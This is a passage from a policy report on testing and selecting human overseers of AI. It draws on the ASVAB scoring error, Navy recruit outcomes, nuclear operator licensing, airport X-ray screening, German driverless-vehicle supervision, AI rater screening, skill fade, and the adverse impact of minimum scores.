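The services introduced a new battery with a corrected scale on 1 October 1980. Maier and Grafton (1981), in *Scaling Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Form 8AX*, explain that researchers normed it three times, on applicants, recruits and high school students, instead of the usual once. The results agreed closely between the 10th and 30th percentiles, where the services make most of their decisions about whom to reject. Angrist (1993), in *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination*, reports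 that the Pentagon also tested a national sample of young people, which replaced the men of 1944 as the reference group in 1984.

### How many recruits the error let in

The Defense Department had reported that about 6% of recruits were in Category IV. Maier and Grafton put the correct figure at about 30%. In the Army, 46% of 1979 recruits were in Category IV, according to Angrist's figures.

CNA says the services took in about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible. By another count, 423,590 recruits were in Categories IV and V. The second figure should be larger, because many Category IV scores were high enough for high school graduates to enlist, but the gap seems too small. Only half of the men in these categories in Boyer's Navy sample were ineligible. If the same were true of all 423,590 recruits, about 210,000 would have been ineligible, not 360,000.

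The figure of 360,000 may therefore include eligible people whom the error had placed in too high a category. If 30% of recruits were in Category IV and the services reported only 6%, the error hid four-fifths of the low scorers. Four-fifths of 423,590 is about 339,000, which is close to CNA's number. The other services may also have enlisted a larger share of ineligible people than the Navy did. Boyer cites one estimate that about a quarter of the Army's recruits in these years should have failed.

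### How the wrongly enlisted sailors did

Boyer followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy between July and September 1977. Rescoring their tests showed that 1,581 of them, or 12%, should not have got in. The Navy's records showed who was still serving on 1 July 1980, who had reached pay grade E-4, and who had completed an A-School, the Navy's course for a particular trade.

The eligible men did better on all three measures. About 71% of them were still serving, compared with 57% of the ineligible men, who were also promoted more slowly. Only 89 of the 1,581 ineligible men stayed, reached E-4 and completed a school.

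Much of this difference has to do with schooling. About 72% of the ineligible men had no diploma or equivalent certificate, compared with 25% of the eligible men. The table, based on figures in *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, separates the two influences and omits the small groups with other qualifications.

| Group | Number | Still serving | Completed an A-School |
|---|---|---|---|
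| Eligible, with diploma | 7,371 | 79% | 57% |
| Ineligible, with diploma | 390 | 75% | 19% |
| Eligible, without diploma | 2,771 | 55% | 29% |
| Ineligible, without diploma | 1,144 | 51% | 14% |

Lacking a diploma lowered the share of men still serving by 24 percentage points, while being below the aptitude standard lowered it by only 4 among men with the same schooling. If the eligible men had matched the ineligible men in schooling, about 61% would have stayed, so schooling accounts for roughly three-quarters of the original gap. Eligible men in Category IV, who needed a diploma or certificate to get in, stayed more often than those in Category IIIB (74% versus 65%).

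The gap in trade-school success is much wider, but mostly because fewer of the ineligible men attended. About 52% of the eligible men finished or failed an A-School, compared with 17% of the ineligible men. Of those, 94% of the eligible men and 90% of the ineligible men passed. The Navy presumably sent only the more promising ineligible men, so the others might have failed more often had they gone. Even so, Boyer's figure of 89 successes is harsh, because it counts every man the Navy never sent to a school as unsuccessful.

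The 87 men whose raw scores fell in Category V did better than the other ineligible men, with 80% still serving. Boyer suggests that the group may be too small for this result to be reliable, but the cause is probably a fault in the records. The faulty and corrected tables agree at the bottom of the scale, where 23 correct answers give the 9th percentile, yet only 13 men had a Category V percentile on file when they enlisted. At least 74 of the 87 therefore had a raw score that did not match their recorded percentile, and many of them may have scored higher than the raw figure suggests.

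Boyer concluded that the Navy should not lower its standards as long as it could find enough recruits. The results support this for jobs that need technical training. They give less support to a high aptitude minimum where the main concern is retention, because having a diploma predicted retention far better than aptitude did.

### Why this is better evidence than Project 100,000

Project 100,000 was a public programme with a political purpose, and the services kept track of the men in it. After 1976, neither the recruits nor their instructors and commanders knew who had fallen below the standard, so instructors could not give these recruits extra help, or supervisors mark them down, for having done so. The recruits were also volunteers who wanted high scores, whereas some able men had failed on purpose during the draft.

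The comparison is still not an experiment, because nobody assigned men at random to be above or below the standard. The two groups differed in schooling and probably in other ways that the records don't show. The Navy had also tightened its screening three months before the first of Boyer's men joined, so the low scorers who still got in may have been better prospects than those of 1976.

Boyer's study also did not test how well the men did their jobs, and other things affect its measures. A sailor may leave because he dislikes the Navy, and promotion depends partly on time served and vacancies. For an employer of AI overseers, the study is evidence about who will finish training and stay, but only indirect evidence about who will catch mistakes.

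Sims found that some recruiters were helping applicants cheat by coaching them on the test, and the Marine Corps used a method he devised to identify these recruiters and stop them. A man who had learned the answers might appear eligible even after Boyer rescored his test, so some of the "eligible" men may have been below the standard. This would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

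Coaching and faulty norms both raise scores, but they need different remedies. Researchers can correct a faulty norms table afterwards and rescore old tests, because the error is the same for everyone with the same raw score. They cannot correct for coaching this way, because only some people are coached and a coached 40 looks the same as an uncoached 40. The committee's remedy was to introduce additional versions of the test with new AFQT questions, because it considered the AFQT questions the most likely to leak.

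### Official coaching since 2022

The Army and Navy now run courses that openly prepare low-scoring recruits to retake the test. The Army began its Future Soldier Preparatory Course in July 2022, after recruiting fell short. The Navy added an academic course to its own programme in January 2024. Both courses last three weeks, and recruits who don't pass can repeat them for up to about 90 days. A separate track helps recruits with too much body fat.

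The rules and results below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| | Army academic course | Navy academic course |
|---|---|---|
| AFQT percentile on entry | 21–30 | 10–30 |
| Needed to pass | 31 | At least 10 points higher |
| Published result | 92.2% graduated (by January 2025) | 51.5% went on to basic training (June to September 2024) |

The difference in results does not show that the Army teaches better. An Army recruit who enters at the 30th percentile must gain one point, while every Navy recruit must gain at least ten. The Navy also accepts people with much lower scores, and its figure covers only four months. Other sources give different rates for the Navy course.

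About 22,600 people attended the two tracks of the Army's preparatory course in fiscal 2024, and the course supplied about a quarter of the Army's new enlisted soldiers that year. By March 2025, 4,865 recruits had completed the Navy's academic track.

### Higher scores and better sailors

The Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Navy's Future Sailor Preparatory Course* (2025) found that the course effectively prepared recruits to meet the enlistment standard, but did not examine how they performed later. The course consists of tutoring, practice tests, and classes in mathematics, vocabulary and reading comprehension, the subjects the AFQT covers. Such a course should raise scores whether or not it makes anyone a better sailor.

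Some of the gain may be real. A recruit who has forgotten fractions can relearn them in three weeks and may then do better in a technical course. The DoD Inspector General's *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (2025) also examined the Army's academic track. According to the Congressional Research Service, many trainees in that track had difficulty speaking or understanding English. Their first scores may have understated their ability to reason, although they would still need English to follow instructions.

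Trainees can also pass by chance. Army policy requires six months between tests, but the inspectors found that trainees could retake theirs after as little as seven days. Suppose a trainee's ability is at the 25th percentile, and luck on the day typically moves a score by 0.3 standard deviations. Without learning anything, this trainee would have about a 28% chance of reaching the 31st percentile on one attempt, and a 62% chance of reaching it at least once in three. The course also selects people because their first score was low, and some of them were just unlucky that day.

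There is little evidence on how graduates perform later. The Navy told the Congressional Research Service that the course's graduates complete basic training and their terms of enlistment at higher rates than other recruits. But the academic track had not been open long enough for its graduates to finish a normal term of several years. In the four months of published figures, only about half of its participants reached basic training. Comparing graduates with all other recruits would favour the course, because it had already removed many people likely to drop out. Such a course may be useful even if it teaches little, but its benefit would then come from selection.

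The Army intends to keep its course. Seck (2026) reports in *Army's Future Soldier Prep Course here to stay amid recruiting boom* that Lieutenant General Johnny Davis sees "radical improvement" among participants. Improvement during a course is weak evidence of later performance, as the reading classes in Project 100,000 showed.

A fair study would compare each graduate with two other recruits, one who had the graduate's original score and took no course, and one who reached the graduate's final score on the first attempt. If graduates perform like the higher-scoring recruits, the course has improved their ability, but if they perform like the lower-scoring ones, it has mostly improved their test results. Researchers would need both scores for each graduate.

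In December 2025 the DoD Inspector General's *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025) raised concerns about how the department counts graduates of these courses. Army Times' *Army, Navy underreported low-scoring recruits, DOD watchdog finds* (2025) explains that the Army and Navy had used scores from after the courses instead of the original ones, which made the number of Category IV recruits look smaller and risked bypassing the legal limits. The Pentagon disputes the finding. A Senate committee wanted to require the department to track and report both scores, but Congress left this out of the final law.

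### Keeping the scale of an overseer test fixed

An organisation that tests AI overseers will have to replace its seeded errors regularly, because candidates talk to each other and new models make different mistakes. If the new errors are easier to spot, the same pass mark will admit weaker people. The organisation can prevent this by equating the two sets, as the military does. It would give both sets to the same group of overseers, with half taking the old set first. If 30% of the group catch fewer than 15 errors on the old set and 30% catch fewer than 17 on the new one, a pass mark of 15 should become 17.

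The pass rate cannot show whether the scale is right, because if more candidates pass this year, they may be better or the test may be easier. The 1976 committee went wrong by relying on figures of this kind. To check the scale, the organisation needs an independent group, such as experienced overseers who have never seen either set, and ideally a second group with different weaknesses. The people who run this check should not be responsible for filling posts, since a stricter scale makes posts harder to fill.

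Coaching is harder to rule out, because some of it is good training. Teaching a doctor to compare every proposed dose with the patient's blood values will also help with real errors, while telling the doctor which cases contain the planted errors helps only with the test. Someone who normally catches 60% of errors, but has learned where 10 of the test's 20 are, can expect to catch 16 and reach a pass mark of 80%.

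Mixing in errors that no candidate has seen before would expose this, because a coached candidate would catch nearly all the old errors but far fewer of the new ones, provided the two kinds are equally hard. One person's results would be too noisy to prove anything, but the same pattern among many candidates from one trainer or staffing agency would justify an investigation. Candidates who retake the test should get new errors each time, and the organisation should keep their first scores alongside the later ones. It could then check whether people who passed after retraining catch as many errors at work as those who passed on the first attempt.

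## Licences and task tests in other supervisory jobs

An employer can test people on the job itself, rather than setting a minimum for aptitude, and keep testing them for as long as they hold the job. Regulators already do this in some jobs where people supervise machines. US nuclear reactor operators must pass yearly tests to keep their licence, airport X-ray screeners are tested with planted threats while they work, and Germany has rules on who may supervise driverless vehicles.

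### Reactor operators

Automatic systems do much of the routine work in a reactor's control room, and operators have to recognise when something has gone wrong and deal with it. In the United States, anyone who works the controls needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and anyone who directs that work needs a senior licence. The rules, known as Part 55, are set out in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the online federal code, as it stood in July 2026. A candidate goes through these steps:

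1. A physician examines the candidate's health.
2. The candidate completes the plant's training programme. This includes at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (which governs how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away), made on the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room.
3. The employer certifies the training, confirms that it needs another operator and asks for the examination.
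4. The candidate takes a written examination on a sample of 14 subjects, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. Senior operators have seven more.
5. The candidate takes an operating test, partly on a walk through the plant and partly on a simulator. The test covers a sample of 13 kinds of task, such as reading instruments, responding to alarms and working with the rest of the crew.

Part 55 sets no minimum for general mental ability. The examinations are based on a systematic analysis of what operators do, so a candidate who reasons well but doesn't know the plant will fail.

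Part 55 relies on an NRC manual, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), for its pass mark. Candidates need 80% to pass the written examination. In the simulator test, a serious mistake counts for more than a low total. According to NRC slides, a candidate loses three points for one "critical performance deficiency" and fails for more than one. If a mistake would have had serious safety consequences, the examiner can recommend failing a candidate who otherwise has enough points, but the NRC's licensing office has to agree.

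A test for AI overseers could copy this rule. A doctor who catches 19 of 20 planted errors but approves a fatal dose probably shouldn't pass, even though the total score would be high enough.

Plants may write their own examinations and could make them too easy, so the NRC reviews each one before anyone takes it. In a worked example in the manual by Scheetz and colleagues, reviewers reject 4 of 15 practical tasks and 3 of 33 simulator events, or 14.6% of the operating test. An AI deployer that writes its own seeded errors could also make its test too easy, and at present nobody checks it.

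A candidate who fails can apply again after two months, with a statement of the extra training received. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. These delays make it hard to pass by retaking the test until lucky, whereas trainees in the Army's preparatory course could retake the aptitude test within days.

The licence covers one plant and lasts up to six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts at most two years.

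The standard requalification programme makes operators practise events that most of them will never see at work. They rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They also practise changing the reactor's power by hand every year. Plants can use a different programme if the NRC approves it.

It is hard to tell from examination pass rates how many people fall short, because plants decide whom to put forward. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*, ten people from a class of twenty took the senior examinations at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2011, nearly two years after the class had started preparing. Even if all ten had passed, only half the class would have earned a senior licence that spring. This is one class at one plant, so it is weak evidence about the national figure.

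### Lighter rules where people matter less

The NRC now has a second set of rules, Part 53, which became final in March 2026. Some new reactors are designed to stay safe without human action. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that such plants can use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need individual licences for a particular site.

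These operators still take tests. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the plant chooses the examination methods, passing criteria and time between retests, and the NRC must approve them. An operator who fails or misses a retest must stop work until they complete any training they need and pass a retake. The newer rule is stricter here than Part 55, which only lets the NRC require more training before the operator returns.

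NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists Part 55 among the regulations under revision, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) says the NRC's September proposal aims to remove outdated requirements and allow more flexibility.

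Part 53 makes the test stricter the more safety depends on the person. This principle suits AI oversight well, but it is difficult to apply. Engineers can often show that a reactor will cool itself without help, but an AI developer who wanted lighter rules for overseers would have to show that the system is safe when nobody catches its errors, and those errors are much harder to predict.

### Airport X-ray screeners

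Screeners' work is much like checking AI output for errors. They look at a long series of images, nearly all harmless, and have to spot the few that are not.

In the United States, the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 requires airport screeners to pass a federal selection examination. They need a high school diploma or equivalent experience, and must meet standards for eyesight, hearing and colour perception. New screeners then get at least 40 hours of classroom teaching, or an equivalent programme, and 60 hours of on-the-job training, followed by another examination. Supervisors evaluate them every year. A screener who fails an operational test must complete remedial training before doing that task again.

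European rules are more specific about testing image recognition. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, people who operate X-ray equipment take a standardised image recognition test for their first certificate and must renew the certificate at least every three years. They also do regular image training and testing between renewals. The published regulation gives no pass mark.

Some airports also test applicants on X-ray images before hiring them. Psychologists in Zurich developed a test of 256 images, half of which contain a gun or a knife. Applicants need no training because everyone knows what these weapons look like. The weapons are harder to spot when they are turned to an odd angle, lie behind other objects or sit in a cluttered bag. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT as Pre-Employment Assessment Tool* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger,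 2006) found that screeners hired with the test later detected more threats than those hired without it. The two groups joined at different times, so other changes may have contributed.

The Zurich test is a narrow aptitude test that measures the visual ability the job uses. Nobody has an equivalent for AI overseers. Such a test might ask applicants to find a contradiction in a long but simple text, which would need attention and reasoning but no specialist knowledge.

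Once screeners are at work, software tests them with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software displays a message that the threat was fictitious if the screener flags the bag, or that the screener missed it if not, and records the result. When a screener flags a bag and no message appears, staff treat the threat as real and search the bag.

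Planted threats solve a problem with examinations, which is that people know they are being examined. They also make threats less rare, so they may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

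The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) treats its projection results as sensitive, so outsiders cannot see how many threats screeners miss. The best-known public figure comes from covert tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests also covered body scanners and searches, so they don't give a failure rate for screeners reading X-ray images. They do show that a checkpoint can fail against people trying to beat it even when its staff pass their regular tests.

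The Spanish agency's guide excludes planted errors from live use for safety. Threat projection can use them live because the software reveals the fictitious threat immediately and there is no real weapon. An AI system could work the same way if it held each output until the overseer had decided, then withdrew the planted ones. This is easy with a proposed code change and possible with most insulin doses, but it would not work with agents that act before anyone approves.

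### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

Germany allows driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas if a person supervises them, usually remotely. This "technical supervisor" can shut off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre. If the vehicle stops because it can't handle a problem safely, the supervisor must find out why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary before letting it continue.

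The qualifications are in Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the federal transport ministry's ordinance, which the legislature last amended in May 2026. Section 14 requires the supervisor to have:

- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering;
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer, successfully completed;
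- a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
- a record that shows reliability, which more than three penalty points rules out.

The supervisor may use assistants, who need at least three years' work experience in transport or the motor trade. At least once a year, the manufacturer must train them in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it. The training ends with a practical test that includes simulated faults.

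The rules for assistants are therefore closer to a task test than the rules for their supervisor. A supervisor who qualified with a degree from 1995 and one course from the manufacturer can keep supervising without ever taking another test under section 14, while the assistants have to deal with simulated faults every year. An engineering degree doesn't show that someone knows how the latest software behaves, though it may ensure a deeper understanding of the vehicle, as the legislators presumably thought.

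Section 14 sets no pass mark for the practical test. The manufacturer provides the training, and its customers would be unhappy if it failed many of their staff. The supervisor has to document that assistants completed the course successfully, but the section doesn't mention recording failures, so the failure rate will probably remain unknown. The authority that approves the operating area receives the owner's declaration that the staff are qualified and can inspect at any time. It can check certificates fairly easily, but it would have to run its own test to check how well the staff perform.

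While the ordinance was in draft, the digital industry association Bitkom criticised its degree requirement in *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022). Bitkom argued that people who help monitor a large fleet don't need a completed technical or academic education, and that requiring one would limit hiring without making anyone safer. Bitkom represents companies that would have to pay these people. Still, the ordinance in force requires experience and a yearly test for assistants instead of a degree, which is reasonable if the test is good.

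### How AI developers screen raters

Developers have given more detail about tests for raters than the law has for any other AI overseer, though mostly in older papers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, describe how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to write and grade answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates did three tasks:

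- They marked which texts were sensitive, for example because they were violent or sexual, and OpenAI compared their marks with its researchers'.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, which OpenAI again compared with its researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a score of 6 on the third, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly. It also asked candidates which kinds of sensitive text they could recognise.

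These were work samples, scored by agreement with OpenAI's researchers. That makes sense for judging tone or sensitivity, where the developer decides what it wants. It is riskier for facts, because a rater loses marks for correcting a mistake the researchers also made.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. Members of this group agreed with each other on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for the screened raters, so screening didn't make raters more consistent. It may have improved them in other ways, since people can agree on a wrong answer. The suppliers may also have already removed the weakest candidates from both groups.

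Meta's screening for its Llama 2 model was closer to an aptitude minimum. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, in which candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue. A later test of 42 questions required them to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time. Meta then compared their grading with its own team's and reviewed answers they had written.

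More recent accounts are less precise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) says that workers from outside platforms compare answers and test the model's safety. It sets out expectations for their pay and conditions but gives no entry test or pass mark. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with doctors, lawyers and other specialists, has used an AI interviewer to screen applicants. A specialist's degree is some assurance of knowledge, as it is for Germany's vehicle supervisors, but a good doctor may still grade answers carelessly.

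A rater's qualifications also help only if the work matches them. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors who graded answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. They had to grade the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A test at hiring can't prevent this mismatch, because no one can pass a test in every subject users ask about. The developer would have to record what each rater has shown they can grade, and send them only that kind of work.

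### Skill fades when the AI does the work

A person who passes a test today may fail it in a year. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point may no longer notice a missing clause.

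The argument is plausible and has some empirical support, most directly from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI.

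The measured drop was 6 percentage points, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have looked less carefully without having lost any ability. But if the AI caused the drop, it did so within a few months, so a yearly test could have come too late.

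Pilots' skills have faded unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the skills closest to oversight: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The study had no measurements from before the pilots got used to automation, so it could not show how much skill each pilot had lost.

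New overseers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Because the experiment was randomised, it is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it covered only one short session.

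Mitchell and colleagues also point out that models trained on human feedback may learn from people whose judgement has declined. Their position paper reports no new data, and the studies it cites vary in strength. Some concern overreliance rather than lost skill. The World Economic Forum article, for example, refers to flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in about 55% of cases even though the information they needed was in front of them. Those pilots could have passed a test of reading instruments, but they didn't look at the information.

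An employer needs to test separately whether overseers can still do the work themselves and whether they are checking the AI's output. For the first test, they work without the AI. For the second, the employer plants errors in their ordinary work. Someone who passes the first test but fails the second needs a different workload or schedule more than another course.

How often to retest depends on how fast skill fades, which nobody has measured for most kinds of oversight. Suppose an overseer starts out catching 80% of errors and loses one percentage point a month, and that retraining at each retest restores the full 80%. If the AI makes 200 serious errors a year, the results are:

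| Time between retests | Average share of errors caught | Serious errors missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of skill | 80% | 40 |
| 3 months | 78.5% | 43 |
| 6 months | 77% | 46 |
| 12 months | 74% | 52 |

Retesting every six months instead of every year prevents six errors a year, and retesting every three months prevents three more. If skill faded three times as fast, each gain would triple.

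Practice can slow the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum article both recommend that employers deliberately preserve skills, which the article compares to pilots flying without autopilot. A minimum number of shifts, as in Part 55, would do little for an AI overseer who spends every shift approving the AI's output. Part 55's requirement to change a reactor's power by hand is a better model. For a radiologist, the equivalent would be reading some scans before seeing the AI's opinion, which would also regularly measure unaided skill.

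### What each kind of test catches

A task test has to match the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. Reactor operators and vehicle supervisors mainly have to take over, so their tests use simulated faults. Screeners mainly have to detect, so their tests use images. An overseer could pass a detection test and still not know how to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files.

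The table compares the methods these jobs use with an aptitude test.

| Method | Problems it can catch | Problems it misses | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude test | Slow learning | Lack of subject knowledge, careless checking | Slowly, if the questions stay secret |
| Degree or certificate | Lack of formal training | Faded or outdated skill | As the field changes |
| Written job examination | Gaps in knowledge | Failure to notice a problem without a prompt | When procedures or the system change |
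| Simulated task | Inability to spot or handle known faults | Carelessness on an ordinary day | When the system changes |
| Planted errors in live work | Inability and carelessness | Kinds of error that nobody has planted | When the system changes or overseers learn the errors |

Every test of the task itself needs an answer key. Screeners' tests have one because the software that inserts the image of a gun also records its position. Where the right answer is disputed, as it often is in hiring, a test measures agreement with whoever wrote it, as OpenAI's ranking test did. An employer could use only cases on which independent experts agree, but those are likely to be easier. An aptitude test avoids the problem only because its questions are unrelated to the job.

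Keeping a task test current also costs money. The NRC requires a simulator used for certain training to match the reactor's most recent load of fuel. An AI model can change far more between versions than a reactor does between refuellings. Suppose a new version arrives every two months and requires 50 new planted errors, each of which takes an expert two hours to write and check. That comes to 600 hours a year, or about a third of a full-time job. An organisation with 200 overseers would spend three hours of expert time per overseer a year, while a clinic with four would spend 150. Small deployers could hardly afford this alone, so the provider or an industry body would have to maintain a shared set of errors and keep it confidential.

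When a new version of an AI system has just come out, a task test can include only the kinds of error that people already know about. Overseers who pass it have shown that they can catch the previous version's mistakes. An old aptitude score may be a better predictor than last month's task test of how soon they will recognise new kinds of error.

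## Who a minimum score excludes and what the law allows

An aptitude score may stay useful longer than a task test, but a minimum score excludes a larger share of some groups than of others. A selection rule has adverse impact if one demographic group passes at a markedly lower rate than another. This can happen even when everyone takes the same test and the employer does not intend to discriminate. In the United States, cognitive tests are especially likely to have adverse impact, because the average scores of Black and white applicants differ more on them than on other common hiring methods.

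### How a cut score produces adverse impact

Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the first group averages 0.8 standard deviations higher. An employer sets the minimum at a score that 90% of the first group reaches, which is 1.28 standard deviations below that group's average. That score is only 0.48 standard deviations below the second group's average, so about 68% of the second group passes. The impact ratio, which is the lower pass rate divided by the higher, is 0.76. The table shows how the ratio changes with the cut score and the gap between the groups.

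| First group's pass rate | Second group's pass rate, gap of 0.8 | Impact ratio | Second group's pass rate, gap of 0.4 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 0.84 | 89% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.76 | 81% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 39% | 0.56 | 55% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.42 | 34% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.19 | 5% | 0.46 |

By this measure, a low minimum does much less harm than a high one, but comparing failure rates makes the low minimum look worse. With a gap of 0.8 and a minimum that 90% of the first group reaches, the second group fails about three times as often as the first (32% compared with 10%). At the highest minimum in the table, almost everyone in both groups fails, so the failure rates are nearly equal.

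A weak test also rejects many good workers from the lower-scoring group. Suppose its validity is 0.31, and people with the same score do the job equally well on average in either group. The groups' average performance then differs by 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.25 standard deviations, much less than the 0.8 gap in their scores. If half the higher-scoring group passes, the test accepts about 60% of the people in that group who would perform above its average, but only about 30% of the people in the lower-scoring group who would perform above that same level. The test also doesn't measure knowledge or care, which help make a good overseer.

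### What an employer loses by dropping the test

*Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving out the cognitive ability test when combining hiring methods generally had little or no effect on validity and substantially reduced adverse impact. The paper used the lower validity estimates from 2022 and the same six methods that Sackett and colleagues had combined, including ability tests and structured interviews. Psychologists had long assumed that employers who gave cognitive tests less weight would hire a more diverse staff but predict performance much less well.

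For example, an employer might add together the scores from an ability test with a validity of 0.31 and a gap of 0.8 between two groups, and a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and a gap of 0.2. The gaps are invented, as is the correlation of 0.2 between the two methods. The total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.2) = 1.55, a validity of (0.31 + 0.42) / 1.55 = 0.47, and a gap of (0.8 + 0.2) / 1.55 = 0.65.

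| Method | Validity | Second group's pass rate when half the first group passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test alone | 0.31 | 21% | 0.42 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.47 | 26% | 0.52 |
| Interview alone | 0.42 | 42% | 0.84 |

Dropping the test lowers validity by 0.05 and raises the impact ratio from 0.52 to 0.84. If the test's validity were 0.51, as estimated in 1998, the two methods together would have a validity of 0.60, and dropping the test would lower it by 0.18. The trade-off used to look larger largely because researchers thought the test was more predictive.

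Berry and colleagues found that an employer who wants an impact ratio of 0.80 still has to give up some validity, because other selection methods also have gaps between groups. The loss is smaller than researchers had thought. The same researchers made the 2022 revision, so anyone who thinks that revision went too far should expect a larger loss. Their result also assumes that the employer has other good methods, which a developer screening thousands of raters may not have.

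Tests with seeded errors were not among the six methods, so their adverse impact is unknown. It could be considerable if the tests require a lot of reading in a candidate's second language.

### What the scoring error did to minority recruitment

Angrist used the correction of the 1976–1980 scoring error to measure how a higher minimum score changes who enlists. The study linked the records of applicants and recruits from 1976 to 1982 and analysed about 700,000 white and 287,000 nonwhite men. Rescoring the old tests showed each man's true score, so Angrist could compare how enlistment changed among low scorers, whom the correction affected, and among high scorers, whom it did not.

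A white man whose true score was in Category IV was 37 percentage points more likely to qualify in 1977 than in 1982, and 22 points more likely to enlist. For nonwhite men, the differences were 21 and 20 points. The error helped a smaller share of nonwhite men qualify, because more of them had a diploma and could already get in with a lower score. But the nonwhite men it did help were more likely to enlist than the white men it helped.

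Combining all the years and score groups, Angrist estimated that disqualifying 1,000 white applicants prevented 477 enlistments, while disqualifying 1,000 nonwhite applicants prevented 575. A simple comparison of qualified and unqualified men had given almost the same estimate for white and nonwhite applicants (315 and 320), but it is less trustworthy because qualified men also differ from unqualified ones in age, schooling and other things that affect whether they enlist.

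Angrist then calculated what would have happened in 1982 if the services had rejected everyone in Category IV. The rule would have disqualified about 20,300 white and 23,600 nonwhite applicants. If qualified applicants in both groups had enlisted at the same rate, nonwhite men would have lost 16% more enlistments than white men. At the estimated enlistment rates, they would have lost 55% more, 13,800 compared with 8,900. The share of applicants meeting the basic standard would have fallen from 84% to about 78% among white men and from 64% to about 44% among nonwhite men. The impact ratio would have dropped from 0.76 to 0.56.

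These estimates leave out people whom a higher minimum may discourage from applying. They also come from military recruiting in a period when many Black Americans saw the services as an attractive employer. Still, a minimum changes a workforce most when the people it rejects have few better offers and would have taken the job. That should hold for AI overseers too, and rating work that pays well by local standards could easily be such a job.

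### What US law asks of an employer

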